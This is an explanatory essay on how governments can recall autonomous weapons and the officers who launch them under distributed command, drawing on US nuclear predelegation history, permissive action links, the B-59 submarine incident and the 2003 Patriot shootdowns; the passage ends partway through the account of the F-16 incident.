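# Recalling autonomous weapons when many local commanders can launch them

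## Delegated command and the two kinds of recall

Armed forces often let officers in the field attack without asking first, so that they can keep fighting if an enemy destroys their headquarters or cuts them off from it. Some of those officers now have autonomous weapons, which find and strike targets without human input after launch. A government that wants the fighting to stop must reach the officers, and perhaps also the weapons already launched.

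Suppose two countries agree to a ceasefire that starts at noon. One of them uses distributed command, in which many officers below the national leadership may each order attacks without asking first. It has thirty of these local commanders. Higher command, the political or military authority that gave them this permission, orders all thirty to stop. Twenty-four get the order within minutes. The other six are out of contact, some because the enemy is jamming their radios and some because they have gone silent to avoid detection. Eleven of the country's attack drones are also in the air at noon. Seven have a link, a channel over which they can receive orders after launch. The other four have none, and will search a set area until they find a target or run out of fuel at 1:20 p.m.

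The order that reaches the twenty-four is a recall of authority, which withdraws a commander's permission to launch further attacks but leaves the eleven drones flying. Bringing back the seven drones with a link is a recall of the weapon, which covers stopping, diverting or disarming anything already launched or laid. It doesn't prevent the six silent commanders from launching again at half past twelve. Neither kind of recall works on the four drones without a link. They are limited only by constraints, which are limits set before launch, such as the search area, the type of target and the amount of fuel. A constraint can keep a weapon away from a city or end its flight by a known time, but it can't account for a ceasefire that nobody foresaw at launch.

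What the six commanders do next depends on their lost-contact default, which is whether a commander or weapon continues, holds, returns or disarms when no order arrives. Suppose their standing instructions are to continue, and a courier reaches the last commander at 3 p.m. If that commander launched a drone without a link at 2:55 with ninety minutes of fuel, attacks can continue until 4:25 p.m., about three hours after the four drones launched at noon ran out of fuel. The commander nobody can reach is therefore the bigger danger when weapons are short-lived, since each new launch extends the time in which attacks can occur. The weapon itself is the bigger danger in the case of sea mines, which may still be in place months after the commander stopped laying them.

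### Why armed forces delegate

One reason to delegate is speed. The U.S. Army's manual on command and control, *ADP 6-0* (2019), argues in general terms that delegating decisions leaves fewer for senior headquarters to make and lets subordinates respond faster. Another reason is local knowledge, since nobody at the top knows enough to make every important decision in a battle, and the officer on the spot often understands the situation better.

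Delegation also helps a force keep fighting if it loses its headquarters. A force that needs headquarters' consent for each attack stops fighting when headquarters is gone, which gives an enemy who knows this a strong reason to strike there first. Nuclear planners faced this problem early because they wanted weapons that would always fire on a valid order and never without one. In a more recent case of delegation, Iran's provincial commands were working from "general instructions" in March 2026.

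Distance used to produce the same result without enemy action. *Technology-Enabled Mission Command*, in War on the Rocks, gives the example of John Paul Jones, a Revolutionary War captain whom the American navy had to trust to act alone because it had no reliable way to reach a ship at sea. Modern units may make themselves hard to reach on purpose. In *Decentralized Decision Making*, Boone (2021) expects hiding radio emissions to become the new camouflage, leaving immediate combat decisions to people at the front.

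In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, however, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) worried that new technology would draw command up to the political or strategic level, and asked whether it would end the tradition of delegation altogether. A leader who can watch a battle live will be tempted to run it, but can do so only while the network works. A force could easily centralise command in peacetime and then have to delegate it in war when the radios fail, giving its officers real independence for the first time.

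### Mission command and advance authority

Western armies usually delegate through mission command, in which the superior states the aim and the subordinate chooses the means. The idea comes from nineteenth-century Prussia. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* attributes its development by Prussian generals mainly to distances and speeds that had grown too great for anyone to direct a battle from the centre. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders and thought the benefit of constant personal intervention "largely illusory". The U.S. Army manual cites a recent example, the 2003 "thunder runs" into Baghdad. David Perkins, who commanded a brigade in them, credited his superiors with making their intent clear and then trusting their subordinates' judgment.

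Advance authority, also called pre-delegation, is narrower. It is permission to fire that higher command gives before the event, often on the condition that contact has failed. For example, an order might let commanders fire at listed targets if they hear nothing from the capital for six hours after an attack.

An officer can have freedom over how to carry out a mission without having authority to use a weapon, and vice versa. A brigade commander with wide freedom over routes and timing may still need permission to use a particular weapon, and under the Army manual, commanders are expected to identify the decisions they will keep for themselves. A missile officer with advance authority to fire may be free only to decide whether to fire at a fixed list of targets.

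Losing contact also has different effects under the two arrangements. An officer under mission command keeps pursuing the last aim a superior set, whereas an officer under conditional advance authority gains permission to fire. The jamming or missile strike that triggers this permission also blocks the message that would revoke it, and the trust between superior and subordinate that mission command depends on cannot restore contact.

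Under the Army's doctrine, a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility. If subordinates keep firing after a ceasefire, the leadership is still responsible for attacks it may have had no means of stopping.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This definition follows Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition. The directive classifies weapons by the human role in choosing and engaging targets, not by the machine's sophistication. It excludes mines, although a laid mine also acts without further human input and is often harder to take back than a drone.

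A missile or drone that flies to fixed coordinates falls outside the definition. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, separate a weapon into four functions (mobility, navigation, targeting and triggering) and observe that precision-guided munitions move and trigger themselves, and sometimes navigate, while a person still does the targeting. Such a missile may also be impossible to recall, but its owner knows where it will land and roughly when, which is enough to warn the other side at five past noon. Nobody can give that warning about a drone searching a district for vehicles.

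A remotely piloted drone is different again, because a person flies it and picks the target over a link. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that a single small strike drone in the Ukraine war has three to six people behind it, including a commander who decides whether to engage. A stop order that reaches that team in time can still end the attack. If jamming or terrain cuts the link, most such drones fall out of the sky or drift off course, which is a kind of lost-contact default, though nobody designed it. Autonomy lets a drone carry on without the link, which is much of its appeal to armies under heavy jamming, but it also means that losing the link no longer ends the attack.

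Soldiers and officials describe the human role with three phrases. A weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets that a person has selected. A weapon with a human on the loop can engage by itself while a person watches and can halt it. A weapon with a human out of the loop selects and engages targets with no further human intervention.

Those labels describe a weapon whose link works. A supervisor who loses the link can no longer halt the weapon, so a weapon with a human on the loop becomes one with a human out of the loop unless its designers made it stop when the link fails. This matters more as people supervise weapons instead of selecting their targets. In its revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, the Pentagon envisages systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*,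 a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

The number of officers with such weapons is also likely to grow. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* summarises Army guidance of October 1, 2026, which directs the service to create autonomous units across its formations, including aviation, armor, artillery and engineers. The guidance also calls for faster fielding of "autonomous fires", meaning strikes at range, by fiscal year 2028.

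### Five ways a stop order fails

A stop order goes from higher command to the local commander, who sends it on to the weapon. The process can fail at either step, or before higher command sends the order.

Higher command may never send the recall order, because the people with the power to give it may be dead or quarrelling over who is in charge. They may also send it to the wrong list of units, because an officer who can launch without asking may not have reported the launch yet.

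The recall order may not reach the local commander, for example because of jamming or broken relays. A unit under radio silence can often still listen, but it can't acknowledge the order without giving away its position, so higher command doesn't know whether it arrived.

The local commander may not believe a recall order. A forged ceasefire order would be an easy way to disarm an opponent, and officers know this, so they want a code or a familiar voice. After a strike on headquarters, the genuine order may come from a successor they have never heard of, who lacks the codes and contradicts what they heard the day before, so it is reasonable for them to be suspicious. Stricter authentication blocks more forgeries but also more genuine orders from a damaged headquarters.

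The local commander may disobey the order. Some will refuse from anger, or because they think the enemy is cheating. An officer can also disobey in good faith. Mission command teaches subordinates to pursue the superior's aim when conditions change or current orders are no longer relevant, and someone who comes under fire at 12:15 may conclude that the noon order is no longer relevant. Headquarters will find it hard to distinguish disobedience from the previous two failures, since in all three no reply comes back and the attacks continue. The other side can't tell either, and may mistake a dead radio for bad faith.

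The machine may also be unable to carry out a recall order. It may have no receiver or no function for aborting an attack, or it may be two seconds from impact. The 2012 version of the US directive, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted on its release, listed causes of failure in autonomous weapons that included human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attack. The list was concerned with unintended attacks, but any of those faults could also stop an abort command from working. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish between direct and indirect control. Direct control concerns how far a system depends on a human, for example whether an operator can override it. Indirect control is the trust one can place in the system's performance. If a weapon can't be overridden, its owner has to rely on that trust and on any constraints set before launch.

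CSIS argues that programs that fuse sensor feeds, assign targets and determine when to strike themselves meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, whichever drones they direct. If that is correct, a recall has to reach the software too, or the software may keep assigning targets to new drones after the commander has agreed to stop. An advantage is that one command to the software might halt hundreds of drones at once, as long as they still have communications links.

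### Weapons hold, weapons tight, weapons free

Air defence crews already work under a graded constraint called the weapons control status. *Machines Under Command*, a 2026 opinion essay in The American Mind, describes its three settings. Under "weapons hold" a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight" it may also fire at targets it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free" it may fire at anything it hasn't positively identified as friendly. An aircraft that nobody can identify is therefore a permitted target under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight".

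The statuses fit distributed command well. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a doctrine advisory, recommends delegating air defence authority to the "lowest practical level" that the rules of engagement and the defence plan allow. The area air defence commander sets conditions and limits for the control centres below, and may delegate the power to set weapons control status to lower levels. Crews keep the right of self-defence under all three statuses, so even "hold" isn't an order to cease all fire, and a crew that wrongly thinks it is under attack can still shoot.

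A status acts as a constraint while it is in force. Changing it from "free" to "hold" is a partial recall of authority, and like any recall it has to reach the crew. *Machines Under Command* proposes the same system for autonomous weapons. It would set "free" or "tight" in the Taiwan Strait, where, according to the essay, a declared conflict zone would have little civilian traffic, and "hold" in downtown Tehran, where a human would authorise each engagement. A merit of the proposal is that a named officer is responsible for each setting. But it covers only the status a commander chooses beforehand, not a change after launch. A crew can be told at noon that "free" has become "hold", but a drone without a link keeps the status it had at takeoff. A drone on "hold" also needs a link for every authorisation, so under jamming it could not attack at all, which is safe but gives up the main reason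 for making it autonomous.

### Four questions for any case

Controllability is the degree to which higher command can still change what its commanders and weapons do, and how quickly. Four questions show how much of it a force had:

1. Who held authority to fire? The officer named in the plan and the one who could actually launch may be different people.
2. What could withdraw that authority? It might be a voice order, a code, a time limit or someone physically taking the weapon away, and each depends on different equipment surviving.
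3. What was the lost-contact default? The commander has one and the weapon has one, and they needn't match.
4. How long could force continue after an order to stop? Where nothing can recall the weapon, the answer is the time until the last commander stops launching, plus the remaining life of whatever is still out there.

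## Nuclear weapons: advance authority to fire and the locks added later

In the 1950s the United States had to plan for a Soviet strike that killed the president in the first minutes and left commanders around the world with nuclear weapons and no contact with Washington. Presidents gave a few senior commanders advance permission to fire. They also required bombers to turn back unless they received an order to continue, and from 1962 they ordered coded locks for weapons stationed abroad.

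### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear weapons must always fire on a valid order and never without one, which Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, calls the always/never dilemma. Feaver (2017) told the US Senate in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* that adversaries have a powerful incentive to strike early in a crisis if they believe a clever first strike could make the arsenal unusable. But a single unauthorised detonation could escalate to general nuclear war.

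Measures that help with one half of the dilemma can hurt the other. Giving lower ranks the authority to fire makes it harder for an enemy to prevent a response by killing the leadership, but it also lets more people fire by mistake or in the confusion of battle. A coded lock stops a thief or a rogue officer from firing, but also a loyal crew if the code was destroyed along with their headquarters. Requiring two officers to agree reduces the risk that one unstable person can fire, but increases the risk that a genuine order fails because one of them is dead.

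Feaver's 1992 framework sorts states by whether they fear unauthorised use more than a force that fails when it is needed. Under assertive control, political leaders keep the ability to fire to themselves, through custody of the weapons, codes or close supervision, and accept that the force may be useless if they die. Under delegative control, they give officers both the weapons and the means to use them, and accept a higher risk of unauthorised use. Arceneaux's *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (2015) set out to revise this framework. States can also move between the two kinds of control. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications) suggests that some states may change their arrangements as a crisis unfolds, because they can't risk their force failing when it is needed. A state that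 delegated authority during a crisis would then have to take it back when the crisis ended.

Assertive control can also defeat itself. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which the more tightly higher command restricts its subordinates, the more reason they have to invent work-arounds to do their jobs. Higher command may not know about or understand these work-arounds, so it can believe it still holds a veto that its officers have removed.

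### What Eisenhower gave his commanders

In 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised air defence forces in advance to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and, in late 1959, instructions delegating authority to the heads of the Atlantic Command, the European Command and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers. This chronology comes from *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), published by the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that spent years getting the documents declassified.

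Only large attacks could trigger this authority. Burr (2001) lists missiles launched at the United States from a submarine, a large-scale assault on major US forces abroad, and a nuclear attack on the United States itself. The assault abroad did not have to be nuclear, so if Warsaw Pact armies had overwhelmed US forces in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander could have used nuclear weapons first.

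Commanders could act only when there was clearly no time for a presidential decision. According to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, a declassified order from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, their authority was "effective only until it is possible to communicate with the President" or a successor. It therefore ended as soon as contact returned, without a separate order to recall it.

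The Atlantic commander's version, published by the State Department as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, required the commander to identify every possible means of communication in advance and try them all. He could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred only after establishing that communication was impossible. Eisenhower had wanted stronger evidence than a loss of communication. He insisted it be very clear that a commander "knew in fact" that a nuclear attack had taken place. Much of the text is still classified, so the censored passages may have required further proof.

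Eisenhower also tried to limit this authority to very few people. Burr reports that only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and that Eisenhower thought giving such power to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". In other declassified papers, the National Security Archive found that he insisted in December 1958 that nobody pass the authority down, for example to the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, without presidential approval. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, later reported that this had already happened in the Pacific. Admiral Harry Felt, the commander there, lost contact with Washington for part of nearly every day and had delegated the authority to officers below him for use under similar conditions.

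### Kennedy and Johnson revise the instructions

In January 1961, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned President John F. Kennedy that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war if he couldn't reach the president. Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in force, including through the Cuban missile crisis. In January 1963 his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said he feared that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. In March 1964 McNamara recommended that President Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions, which Johnson understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

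Bundy summarised that version for Johnson in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964). Commanders could fire without contacting the president against an incoming air or space attack, or against an imminent missile attack from the sea, if waiting would make it impossible to stop. In both cases they could hit only military targets in the air or at sea. After a nuclear attack on the United States, or a major assault on US forces abroad, they had to make every effort to reach the president first. In response to an assault abroad, they could strike the attacking forces but not the Soviet Union. Commanders had less freedom to order a strike alone the more civilians it was likely to kill.

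But Bundy's summary described retaliation for a nuclear attack as a strike on the Soviet Union. A March 1964 note by General Andrew Goodpaster, director of the Joint Staff, defined the target as the whole "Sino-Soviet" bloc except Yugoslavia (National Security Archive, 2018). China was therefore a target whether or not it had attacked anyone, and Johnson wouldn't have learned this from Bundy's memo. The instructions for a war without a president did not include the option to spare China, which the main US war plan already gave a president.

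Johnson fixed this in October 1968. According to the White House's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968), Defense Secretary Clark Clifford proposed that retaliation target one country rather than both, that it could be limited if the attack was small or accidental, and that a conventional attack receive a conventional response. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous." All the Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) shows that the new instructions could not take effect until every commander had been briefed and the Joint Chiefs had then given the order. The briefings took place on November 4, and the date the chiefs set is still classified. Changing what a handful of senior officers could do therefore took at least twenty days, even though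 the superpowers were at peace with each other and communications were working. It is not publicly known whether any advance authority survives today.

### Withdrawing authority in a crisis: the Jupiter missiles

Kennedy had tried something quicker in October 1962. He thought that if he attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union might strike the American nuclear-armed Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy in reprisal. He wanted the missile crews to understand that they must not fire without his personal order, even under attack.

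The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21* record that the Joint Chiefs opposed any further step. The History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* uses a White House recording to recount the next day's events. Paul Nitze, the official who was supposed to get the order sent, told Kennedy the chiefs thought a new order was unnecessary, because nothing could be fired without a presidential order, and would compromise their standing instructions. He then mentioned that a Soviet nuclear attack on NATO required immediate execution of the European Defense Plan. Kennedy asked what that was, and Nitze told him it was nuclear war. Kennedy insisted on a new order, which General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent within the hour.

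The chiefs probably did believe the rule was already clear. But a crew under bombardment would have had a rule forbidding it to fire and a war plan that called for firing at once. Under Taylor's message, the American custodians were also to destroy the weapons or make them inoperable if anyone tried to fire the missiles without authorisation. Without locks, this was the only way to take back the ability to fire from someone who ignored the order.

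### How permissive action links work

A permissive action link is a coded lock that lets a unit hold a nuclear weapon without being able to detonate it. In July 1962, *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 2* passed on a staff study which concluded that the president could make weapons available to a commander in peacetime while withholding the decision to use them. Without locks, keeping possession separate from the decision to use depended on orders and guards. In 1960, congressional inspectors visiting NATO bases had found allied aircraft on runway alert with usable American bombs aboard. At one German airfield, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

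The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which Kennedy signed on June 6, ordered locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, explained the equipment in an attached memo. Aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electro-mechanical lock that kept the weapon inoperable until someone entered a preset number. On some bombs that engineers couldn't easily modify, a combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug that the bomb needed to work. The plugs would be kept in safes that could destroy their contents.

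The field unit keeps the weapon locked, and a higher headquarters keeps the number that unlocks it. If the president decides to release the weapon, headquarters sends the number with the order. The crew must enter the number before arming the weapon in the ordinary way. If headquarters is destroyed before it sends the number, the weapon stays locked, so its lost-contact default is to hold. Once the crew has the number, however, the lock no longer gives headquarters any control, and a later order to stop depends on the crew's obedience unless somebody locks the weapon again.

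Wiesner recognised that the effect of a lock depended on who held the number that opened it. He wrote that any level of command could hold it, including the American custodial officer with the unit. Giving it to that officer would restore both the readiness and the risk that existed before the locks. He thought the locks would probably give decisive protection against a psychotic individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops in combat, but couldn't fully protect a weapon seized by an organised group. Full protection would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. Later designs came close by permanently disabling the weapon after too many wrong codes or a bypass attempt.

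Kennedy chose the most complete of five options, at an estimated $23.4 million, with installation due to finish in August 1964. The cheapest, at $2.9 million, would have covered only the Jupiters and allied aircraft on quick alert. But in 1974 the defense secretary learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no such locks, and fitting them took about two more years.

### The Minuteman zeros

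Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, told a story that, if true, would illustrate Feaver's paradox well. He said SAC disliked the locks that McNamara had wanted for the missiles and quietly set the codes to eight zeros so that the locks would never stop a crew from launching. When Blair told McNamara years later, McNamara was outraged.

Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military, in reply to a question from the House Armed Services Committee, denied that eight zeros had ever been used to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair pointed to a 1973 technical manual in which the code switches on the launch panel are set to zeros under normal conditions, but this doesn't establish that zeros would have enabled the missile. The dates are also uncertain. Press reports had the zeros in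 use from 1962, but the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that officials were still putting off a decision on locks for these missiles in August 1963.

Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher who has studied the locks, thinks Blair mixed up two devices. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) explains that a permissive action link is inside the weapon, whereas a use control system governs the missile or aircraft that carries it. The locks were meant mainly for weapons that allies or an invading army might seize, rather than for American launch officers. Blair's story is still plausible, though unproven. The zeros didn't surprise Bellovin, because the Pentagon worried a great deal about a lock or procedure preventing a launch.

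### Bombers that turn back and missiles that can't

SAC's bombers had a different safeguard called positive control, at first also known as "fail-safe". On warning of an attack, bombers could take off and fly towards their targets, but only as far as a set point outside enemy territory. To go further, the crew needed a coded order, which it checked against codes carried on board. If no valid order arrived, the aircraft turned back.

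This let a president launch the bombers on uncertain warning, before an attack could destroy them on the ground, without committing to war. If radios failed or the enemy jammed them, the bombers went home. But jamming or the loss of headquarters could also stop an attack that was intended. A bomber past the turn-back point could still come home if a recall order reached it. The Atlantic commander's instructions required him, if he retaliated, to warn crews that they "may be recalled prior to their arrival in the target area".

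An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about half an hour to arrive and can't be recalled. Test missiles carry a destruct command, but operational missiles don't, partly because an enemy who learned the command could use it to stop the whole attack. All control therefore has to come before launch, when time may be very short. The physicist Richard Garwin thought a policy of launching on warning would strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a senior Pentagon official, attacked it in print, according to the National Security Archive (2019). Launching missiles on a false warning could start a nuclear war, whereas bombers sent up on one can be called back.

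### Permission that begins with silence

Each new British prime minister writes letters of last resort to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, and the letters stay sealed in safes on board. A commander opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British state and that no surviving authority can give orders. No letter has been published, but the options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgment and joining an allied navy.

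A submarine commander who loses contact therefore turns to a letter that may forbid firing, whereas under Eisenhower's instructions loss of contact could itself give a commander authority to fire. But the letter can't reflect anything that happens after the prime minister writes it. If London agreed to a ceasefire and then lost all contact with a submarine, its commander might open a letter written years earlier for a different war.

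On October 27, 1962, a Soviet submarine cut off from its government came close to a nuclear incident near Cuba. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) describes how US Navy ships tried to force the submarine, B-59, to the surface with signalling depth charges, small explosives meant as a warning. The Navy didn't know that B-59 had a nuclear torpedo. Washington had sent Moscow a notice explaining the signals, but the submariners apparently never received it.

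The best-known account is by Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer aboard, and appears in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002). Orlov recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the torpedo made ready and shouted that they would die but sink the enemy. Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer, and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, and decided to surface.

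Arkhipov gave a different account of the danger in a 1997 talk. He said that after the submarine surfaced, an American plane's searchlights blinded the men on the bridge, and the captain, Savitsky, could have ordered an emergency dive on instinct. Once the submarine was underwater, Arkhipov said, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at it or around it. According to a press report posted by the National Security Archive, Arkhipov played down both his own role and how close Savitsky came to firing. The Archive thinks the talk implicitly confirms that Savitsky could have used the torpedo, but in its document collection it calls Orlov's story of the order to assemble the torpedo "controversial".

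Popular versions go further and describe a formal veto. In The National Interest's *How 1 Russian Submarine During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Savitsky orders a launch, but the rules require the officers' unanimous approval and Arkhipov refuses. In Orlov's account, Savitsky himself decides to surface after a consultation, which is weaker evidence for a formal veto. The submarine's orders are also in doubt. According to a text from a 2002 conference in Havana, reproduced by Daily Kos (2003), the orders allowed use of the torpedo if the submarine was "hulled", meaning that an attack had made a hole in it. If so, Savitsky had advance authority to fire in one situation and was trying to judge from the sound of explosions whether he was in it.

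Moscow did not stop the torpedo in any of these accounts. Nobody there could have withdrawn Savitsky's authority in time, and the men on board had to work out for themselves whether a war had started.

### Which safeguards would work for autonomous drones

By May 1964 the United States had 766 long-range missiles on land and at sea and 1,080 B-52 and B-47 bombers for its nuclear war plan. These missiles and bombers were very expensive, had trained crews and guards, and were dangerous enough to justify almost any precaution. Armies use far more attack drones, and a frontline unit may use up several in a day. One mistaken drone strike can kill people and break a ceasefire, but it can't destroy a city. Armies will therefore accept far more risk of unauthorised use to have drones that work when needed.

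Coded locks are the most obvious safeguard to copy, and the electronics would be cheap, but a unit under jamming may need the codes before it loses contact. Once it has them, it can launch after a ceasefire, exactly as Wiesner described for the custodial officer. In 1962 his program had no lock for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon that was especially hard to lock because it was small and likely to be near the front line. Drones are smaller, closer to the enemy and much easier to replace. If a lock won't open, a drone unit can often fit another controller or buy another drone, whereas a soldier can't build a new nuclear warhead. Locks could still stop an enemy from immediately using a captured drone, and they suit expensive long-range weapons held in depots better than small drones that units modify themselves.

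Positive control would work better, though only in some places. Bombers needed a message at only one point on their route. A long-range drone could work the same way, turning back unless it received an order before it entered the area where the enemy jams radios. A ceasefire would stop it automatically only if declared before that point. Near the front there may be no such point, because jamming can begin where the drone takes off. A drone that turned back without an order would then be useless, and its users would have good reason to disable the feature. Later proposals for permission that expires unless renewed involve the same trade-off.

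The Atlantic commander's rule about silence would be dangerous to copy for drones. The rule assumed that losing every channel to Washington would be so rare that it meant something terrible had happened. That assumption was shaky even then, if Ellsberg was right that Felt lost contact daily. A drone unit can lose contact several times in an afternoon because of jamming or a broken antenna, so it can infer almost nothing from silence about whether headquarters still exists. The rule that authority lapses when contact returns is safer, but only if commanders have to keep trying to restore contact.

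Eisenhower's limit of six or seven commanders is incompatible with distributed command. A government also can't rely on the kind of discussion that apparently took place aboard B-59. Officers there could doubt what they were hearing, but an autonomous drone searching for vehicles after a ceasefire has no crew to ask whether the war is still on, so the commander has to make that judgment before launch.

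The limits on targets and territory are the easiest of the nuclear rules to apply to autonomous weapons. According to Bundy's summary, a commander facing an assault abroad could hit the attacking forces but not the Soviet Union, and that restriction still applied if every radio failed. Higher command can likewise let a drone unit that has lost contact keep defending its own positions while forbidding new attacks across a border or into a city. Navigation software on the drone can enforce part of such a limit, as long as the drone can still determine its position under jamming. This requires no code from headquarters or link in flight, and a unit that is only trying to defend itself has less reason to get around the limit.

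## Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. The crew that hit the Tornado had only a makeshift connection to its headquarters. The crew that hit the F/A-18 was in contact with its headquarters, which gave the order that led to the launch. A Cold War bomber crew might fly for hours and still be recalled in time, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and perhaps much less.

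### How a battery detects and engages a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station mounted on a truck and up to eight launchers. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a handbook chapter, describes how these parts work together. The radar detects and tracks an object, and a computer in the control station processes the track, which is then labelled unknown, friendly or hostile. The label depends partly on how the object flies and partly on IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. If the target is hostile, the computer can send a launch command by cable or radio. The computer then steers the missile close to the target, where the missile's own seeker takes over.

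Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, an operator can abort the missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, mainly criticises automatic mode for being nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement once it has begun.

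Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are easier to make. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 and told crews not to use automatic mode, but changed its position after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. That war had also produced warning signs. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* lists 20 detections of missiles that weren't there, and cites reports that Patriots fired 22 or 24 missiles at such targets. It found no evidence of further cases after January 23, 1991, presumably because of equipment and software fixes.

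A battery on its own has only the information from its own radar and identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. Its battalion's command centre exchanges tracks with the batteries over a data link and uses separate voice circuits for engagements and for identification. The centre is also connected to higher headquarters and the Air Force, so a battery in full contact receives other units' tracks and air traffic information as well as orders to fire or hold.

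In 2003 Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Crews could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. This permission was a form of advance authority, although it didn't depend on a loss of contact.

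### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry's findings. As the Tornado began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at it. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The crew fired, and the missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

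The symbol was wrong because the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad. They covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado coming in to land also met them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The rules of engagement then let the crew fire in self-defence without asking anyone. The US investigation found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and the RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules. But the rules relied on the computer's classification, so once it had labelled a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile, the crew had permission to shoot it down.

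The identification friend-or-foe system should have caught the mistake, but it failed in two ways. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but the Tornado didn't answer them, most likely because of a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft used a simpler unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery hadn't loaded the Mode 1 codes. The RAF board suspected that poor contact with battalion headquarters had made the codes harder to get.

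That contact was poor because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had full voice and data links. The Ministry of Defence lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributory factors. Here "autonomous" means that the battery was working apart from its battalion, not that the machine fired by itself. In the board's account, the crew launched the missile.

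The RAF board found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, whereas Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put it at less than ten seconds. The two estimates may start from different moments. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

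### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) reports that pilots were already afraid of flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

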